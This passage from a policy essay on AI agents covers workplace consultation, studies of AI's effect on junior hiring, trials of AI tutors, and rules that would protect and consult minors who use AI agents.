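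For the shop, eight weeks of consultation and trial would delay savings of $700 a week, or $5,600 in total. If replacing an employee costs $3,000, preventing two resignations would more than cover that. Better rotas may also pay for themselves. *Doing Well by Doing Good* (2022), by Kesavan, Lambert and colleagues, describes an experiment in which Gap clothing stores with more stable and predictable shifts became about 5% more productive. The experiment did not test consultation, but stable shifts are among the first things that shop workers ask for.

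The objection is strongest for small firms and for trivial changes. A café with four employees doesn't need a staff committee to try a rota app, and a month's consultation about a security update would be absurd. A veto also lets representatives withhold agreement on software to win something unrelated, such as a better canteen. Fixed deadlines would limit this. A rule could give representatives one month to respond, or two if they bring in an expert, and let the employer meanwhile run trials that don't affect anyone's hours, pay or record. It could exempt employers with fewer than, say, 20 staff from formal consultation, but not from the rule that a person decides on dismissals, because a worker in a small shop loses just as much when software dismisses them by mistake.

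## Hearing young people on AI and protecting their ability to decide

Works councils and unions represent people who already have jobs, so when they negotiate with employers, no one represents a graduate who was never hired because software now writes the company's first drafts. Young people also have reason to want a say in rules on AI agents because they are still learning to judge for themselves, and an agent can take over a kind of decision before they have practiced making it. In most countries, they also cannot vote until they are 18.

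In 2020, England cancelled its school-leaving exams because of the pandemic, and the exams regulator used an algorithm to adjust teachers' predicted grades. The algorithm lowered about 39% of them, and some pupils lost university places. After four days of protest, the government went back to the teachers' grades. The algorithm was much simpler than an AI agent, but the pupils were in the same position as anyone an agent makes decisions about, and they were heard only after the results were out.

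### Are employers hiring fewer young people?

The most detailed American evidence comes from ADP, the largest US payroll company. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11% after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, while employment in the other three grew by about 10%. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others.

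This 19% gap arose because firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs, mostly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks rather than to help with them. Young people already in exposed jobs were no more likely to leave or be dismissed than before. Total employment at that age fell by only about 2%, so the gap does not mean that a fifth of young workers lost their jobs. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

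Google economists instead blamed interest rates for young people's lower employment, Fortune (2026) reports. The August 2026 revision makes that unlikely. It finds that young people's employment is 17.9 percentage points lower in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth, and 17.8 points lower after adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates.

Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. Once the comparison adjusts for the share of graduates in each occupation, the difference shrinks to 9.1 points, with a margin of error of about 10 either way. Something unrelated to AI may have hurt young graduates, or AI may hurt them because it is good at what universities teach, in which case the adjustment hides a real effect. The same economists acknowledge in their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*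 (2026), that the gap is also larger in ADP's data than in national surveys, and they do not present their figures as an estimate of what AI caused.

French records show a similar pattern. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (October 2026), based on work with the business school HEC Paris, examined permanent contracts. Between November 2022 and March 2026, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28% in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 7.5% in the least exposed, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*. That is about 75,000 fewer hires a year in the exposed occupations. The difference shrinks with age, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026).

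But young people in those occupations also kept their jobs longer, so 75,000 fewer hires does not mean 75,000 fewer jobs. Endings of permanent contracts fell by 23%, compared with 6% in the least exposed occupations. The Banque de France found no significant difference in total employment between firms that use AI intensively and other firms. These findings are more reassuring for people who already have a contract than for those still looking for one.

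In November 2026, by contrast, Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI was to blame for the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Hiring of young people also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI (Head Topics, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, 2026). An earlier Statistics Canada study, Mehdi and Frenette's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), found that employment had generally grown since late 2022, regardless of a job's exposure to AI. In *The Weakest Link*, Royer and Tapp (2026) attribute more than 89% of the recent rise in Canadian youth unemployment to weak hiring, and find that this weakness is concentrated among teenagers. Teenagers mostly work in shops and restaurants, where a language model can do little of the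 job.

### What would reconcile the studies

The studies conflict partly because they count different things. The American figure is the number of people aged 22 to 25 in work, the French one is new permanent contracts at 21 to 29, and Mehdi and Frenette's youngest group runs from 15 to 29. A fall confined to recent graduates in office jobs could easily disappear in a group that includes teenage shop assistants. The Canadian evidence is consistent with this. Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* reports that employment among Canadians aged 15 to 29 has risen, but also that Signal49's own research found employers more likely to reduce junior roles because of AI.

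The effects of AI and remote work are hard to separate, because the jobs people can do from home are largely the ones a language model can help with. HRD's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs* describes a study by Lambert and Schindler of 243 million hires in four English-speaking countries up to 2025. When they separate the two, the effect of remote work remains but the effect of AI largely disappears. Yet when Brynjolfsson and colleagues apply Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work, the American difference only falls from 17.9 points to 15.2. Both findings could be right, because Lambert and Schindler count hires while Brynjolfsson and colleagues count people in work.

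A statistics agency could do much to settle whether AI or remote work is reducing junior hiring by publishing hires, departures and total jobs for the same narrow age groups, split by education, remote work and whether the employer uses AI to replace tasks. If AI is the cause, junior hiring should fall at firms that use it to replace junior tasks, even in jobs nobody does from home. Hiring should fall just as much in remote jobs that AI does badly if remote work is the cause. Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum have tried part of this with 285,000 firms. AI World reports that junior hiring slowed sharply in AI-adopting firms from early 2023, while senior employment kept growing. But firms choose whether to adopt AI, and adopters may have been planning to hire fewer juniors anyway.

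None of these studies isolates the effect of agents. The American and French data end before Meta launched Muse, and most exposure measures are based on what a language model could do or what people ask a chatbot. Agents can take over whole junior tasks, so the effect may grow, but nobody has measured that yet.

Early-career work also matters to everyone who relies on human oversight. In the mammography experiment, wrong AI suggestions misled beginners far more often than experienced radiologists. If firms stop training juniors, fewer people will be able to overrule an agent in fifteen years. Yet a single firm has little reason to pay for training when competitors can hire away the people it trains.

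The British government's response has been mild so far. In UK Parliament's *Employment* (2026), a minister says that over 400,000 young people are getting AI training and that an industry-led alliance is mapping how entry-level tech work is changing. Neither measure requires employers to keep any work for trainees. In professions where people must oversee agents, a stronger rule would have trainees decide a share of cases themselves before they see the agent's answer.

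### Learning with AI

Three randomised trials of AI tutors published in 2026 had quite different results.

In Sierra Leone, teachers led eight weeks of lessons with Google's Gemini tutor. Maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, according to Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026). That would lift a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile, and Google counts it as more than a year of typical progress. Stronger pupils gained most. Google sells the product, so an independent replication would be useful.

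Pupils in 18 Tennessee middle schools used Khan Academy, an online learning service, with an AI tutor added. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) found small gains, similar to those from Khan Academy without the tutor. Pupils seldom used the tutor, so the trial provides little evidence of what it could do for a pupil who did.

*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared sections of the same courses taught by 30 instructors at a US university. Access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move a median student to about the 36th percentile.

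Some of the difference may be due to who controlled the use of the tutor. A teacher directed its use in Sierra Leone, while pupils in Tennessee could ignore it. But the trials also differed in the pupils' ages, the subject taught and how much help pupils already had, so this explanation is a guess.

An earlier experiment separates the effect of design more cleanly. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, gave nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school pupils an ordinary chatbot, a version that offered teachers' hints and withheld the answer, or no AI. The ordinary chatbot raised marks on practice problems by 48%, but when the pupils then sat an exam without it, they scored 17% worse than those who had never had AI. The hint-giving version raised practice marks by 127%, yet its users did only about as well in the exam as pupils who had never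 had AI, so the better design mostly prevented harm rather than improving learning.

The effect extends beyond schoolchildren. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin of Anthropic (2026) asked 52 mostly junior programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz immediately afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. Among those with the assistant, people who asked it to explain things scored far better than people who had it write or fix the code for them.

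It is harder to measure whether AI weakens judgement outside lessons. Gerlich (2025), in *AI Tools in Society*, surveyed and interviewed people in Britain and found that the youngest relied on AI most and scored lowest on critical thinking. But people who find thinking hard may use AI more, and a one-time questionnaire can't rule that out.

All the learning studies here tested chatbots or assistants that answer when a student asks. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to have a larger effect on skill. This is plausible because a pupil can have an agent log in, do the reading and submit the quiz, and never see the questions. A school that wants to know whether its pupils can still do the work should test them regularly without the software.

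### Three kinds of rule for minors

An age limit is the simplest rule. American companies need a parent's consent before they collect personal data online from a child under 13. In the EU, a service that relies on consent to process data must get it from a parent for anyone under 16, though countries may lower that age to 13. Because these limits cover only data, they leave open whether a 14-year-old may have an agent that spends money. They also require some check on age, which can mean collecting identity documents from adults too.

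A second approach lets parents decide what a child's agent may do. German contract law is a good model because it lets children make their own choices within a budget their parents set. Children from 7 to 17 generally need a parent's agreement to make a contract, but a purchase is valid without it if they pay in full with money a parent gave them to spend. A 15-year-old's agent could buy a €40 game out of pocket money, but could not sign a two-year phone contract without a parent's agreement. In the United States, minors can usually cancel a contract, and they should still be able to when they buy through software. The agent's credential could show sellers that it acts for a minor without naming the child.

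Other rules forbid certain designs even if a parent or child agrees to them. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit people's vulnerability because of their age, if this distorts their behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm. A regulator would struggle to prove both for an agent that merely encourages dependence. California's law on companion chatbots is narrower, but compliance is easier to check. At least every three hours, a chatbot must remind users known to be minors that they should take a break and that it isn't human.

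China has gone further with its 2026 measures on human-like AI, which Zhao traces to worries about emotional dependence and manipulation, especially among minors and older adults. The draft published in December 2025 barred providers from designing services to replace social contact or induce dependence. It required a guardian's consent before a minor could use an emotional companion, and gave guardians tools to see a summary of the child's use, limit the time and block payments. Anyone borrowing these details should work from the final text, which took effect on 15 July 2026.

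Time limits may reduce use less than legislators expect. Zendle and colleagues (2023) studied billions of hours of play after China restricted minors' gaming in 2019 and found no credible evidence that heavy gaming fell. Their data covered players of all ages, so they could have missed a small effect on children. A ban on dependence as a design goal addresses the right problem, but inspectors cannot observe a design goal. A ban on specific features, such as an agent pleading with a child not to log off, would be easier to enforce.

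No one will think of every harmful feature in advance. Participants at the 2026 Ashby Workshops, a private conference on AI policy, designed an independent body to rate AI products for children. They then concluded that the most dangerous interactions would be ones no rating system anticipates, according to Fathom's *The Ashby Workshops* (2026). This supports giving children a simple way to report what an agent did, since they will usually see a new problem before a regulator does.

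### Protection and a young person's own choices

Every protection of this kind also gives an adult power over a child. Suppose a 16-year-old asks an agent to find a clinic, a support group for gay teenagers or help with a violent father. If parents can read the agent's log, the teenager may not ask, and if the father is violent, the log could put them in danger. But a parent who sees nothing cannot notice that the agent is talking a 10-year-old into buying things.

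OpenAI's parental controls, introduced for ChatGPT in 2025, let parents set quiet hours and turn off some features. Parents cannot normally read the conversations, but OpenAI may alert them to signs of serious danger. For agents, it makes sense to separate money and contracts, over which parents have long had authority, from questions and private messages. The ages below are only examples.

| Decision | At 10 | At 13 | At 16 |
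|---|---|---|---|
| Spend pocket money | Parent approves each purchase | Child decides, up to a monthly cap | Child decides, up to a higher cap |
| Start a subscription or sign a contract | Parent | Parent | Parent and child together |
| Give out a home address | Parent | Parent | Child, asked each time |
| Send a message in the child's name | Child, after reading it | Child, after reading it | Child, after reading it |
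| Read the agent's log | Parent | Parent sees spending only | Parent sees spending above the cap |
| Choose school subjects | Child and parent, without the agent ranking them | The same | Child, who may ask the agent for facts |

The rule in the last row protects teenagers' practice at making decisions, which a spending cap does not. A teenager who picks the wrong subject learns something about their own judgement, and most schools will let them switch. But a teenager with no adult to ask may need the agent's opinion more than the practice, which is a reason not to make the agent withhold its opinion on everything, as a strict rule-maker might want.

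Fixed ages are easy to enforce but unfair to some individuals. English medical law uses a test of understanding instead, so a doctor may treat a child under 16 without a parent's consent if the child understands what is involved. Software cannot make that judgement reliably, and a provider that tried would have to question children about their maturity. Fixed ages, with parents able to grant more freedom early, are probably the best option for rules on agents.

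### The right to be heard

The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which almost every country has ratified, applies to people under 18. Under Article 12, a child capable of forming views may express them freely in all matters affecting the child. Governments must give those views "due weight in accordance with the age and maturity of the child". In court and administrative proceedings, the child must have a chance to be heard, directly or through a representative.

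Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child gives children a right to be heard, but not a veto. It sets no minimum age, and the UN committee that oversees the Convention discourages governments from adding one. If a council's AI agent proposes moving a child to another school, somebody has to hear the child before the decision is made. A form with no space for the child's own account would prevent that. Governments writing rules on minors' AI agents should also ask minors about those rules, because the rules affect them.

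The United States has signed the Convention but never ratified it. Article 12 also does not help a 23-year-old who cannot find a first job. People that age can vote, but they need a place in consultations on work. Organisers can find those without jobs through colleges and job centres.

### Two consultations with young people

The UN committee followed its own advice to consult children when it wrote General Comment No. 25 (2021), its guidance on children's rights in the digital environment, which explicitly covers AI. Partner organisations held workshops with 709 children and young people in 28 countries, seeking out participants in widely varied circumstances. The participants asked for help dealing with untrustworthy information and wanted to know what happens to their data and why it is collected.

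The guidance calls on governments to prohibit by law the profiling of children for commercial purposes. It interprets the Convention, but a court cannot fine a company under it. The following year, the EU banned online platforms from showing minors advertising based on profiling. Campaigners had wanted such a ban for some time, and nobody can say how much the workshops contributed.

The Children's AI Summit, held in London in February 2025, was closer to an assembly. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, and Queen Mary University of London brought together about 150 people aged 8 to 18 from across the UK. Their *Children's Manifesto for the Future of AI* called for AI to be fair, safe and less harmful to the environment, and for children to take part in decisions about it.

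The manifesto was meant for world leaders at the AI summit in Paris a week later. There, the British government declined to sign the joint statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, citing doubts about global governance and national security. Nobody had promised the children a reply, so ministers may never have considered what the children wanted, and the decision not to sign doesn't show that ministers rejected it.

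Neither exercise chose its members at random, so confident children with helpful teachers were probably overrepresented in both. For a rule on agents, organisers could choose schools at random, then pupils within them, and separately recruit children who are out of school. They should ask for the child's consent as well as the parent's. Existing polls do not provide a representative sample of children either. Most participants in the ninth round of the Collective Intelligence Project's poll were under 35, but they were recruited through Prolific, which accepts only adults.

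Young people are also the best judges of some questions. A panel of 15-year-olds could say which parts of an agent's log they would hide from their parents, and what they would do if the rule exposed those parts. If half would switch to an agent with no parental controls, the drafter needs to know before the rule takes effect. Panel members soon grow up, so a government that wants continuing advice should replace about a third of them each year. It also has to reply to their proposals while they are still affected.
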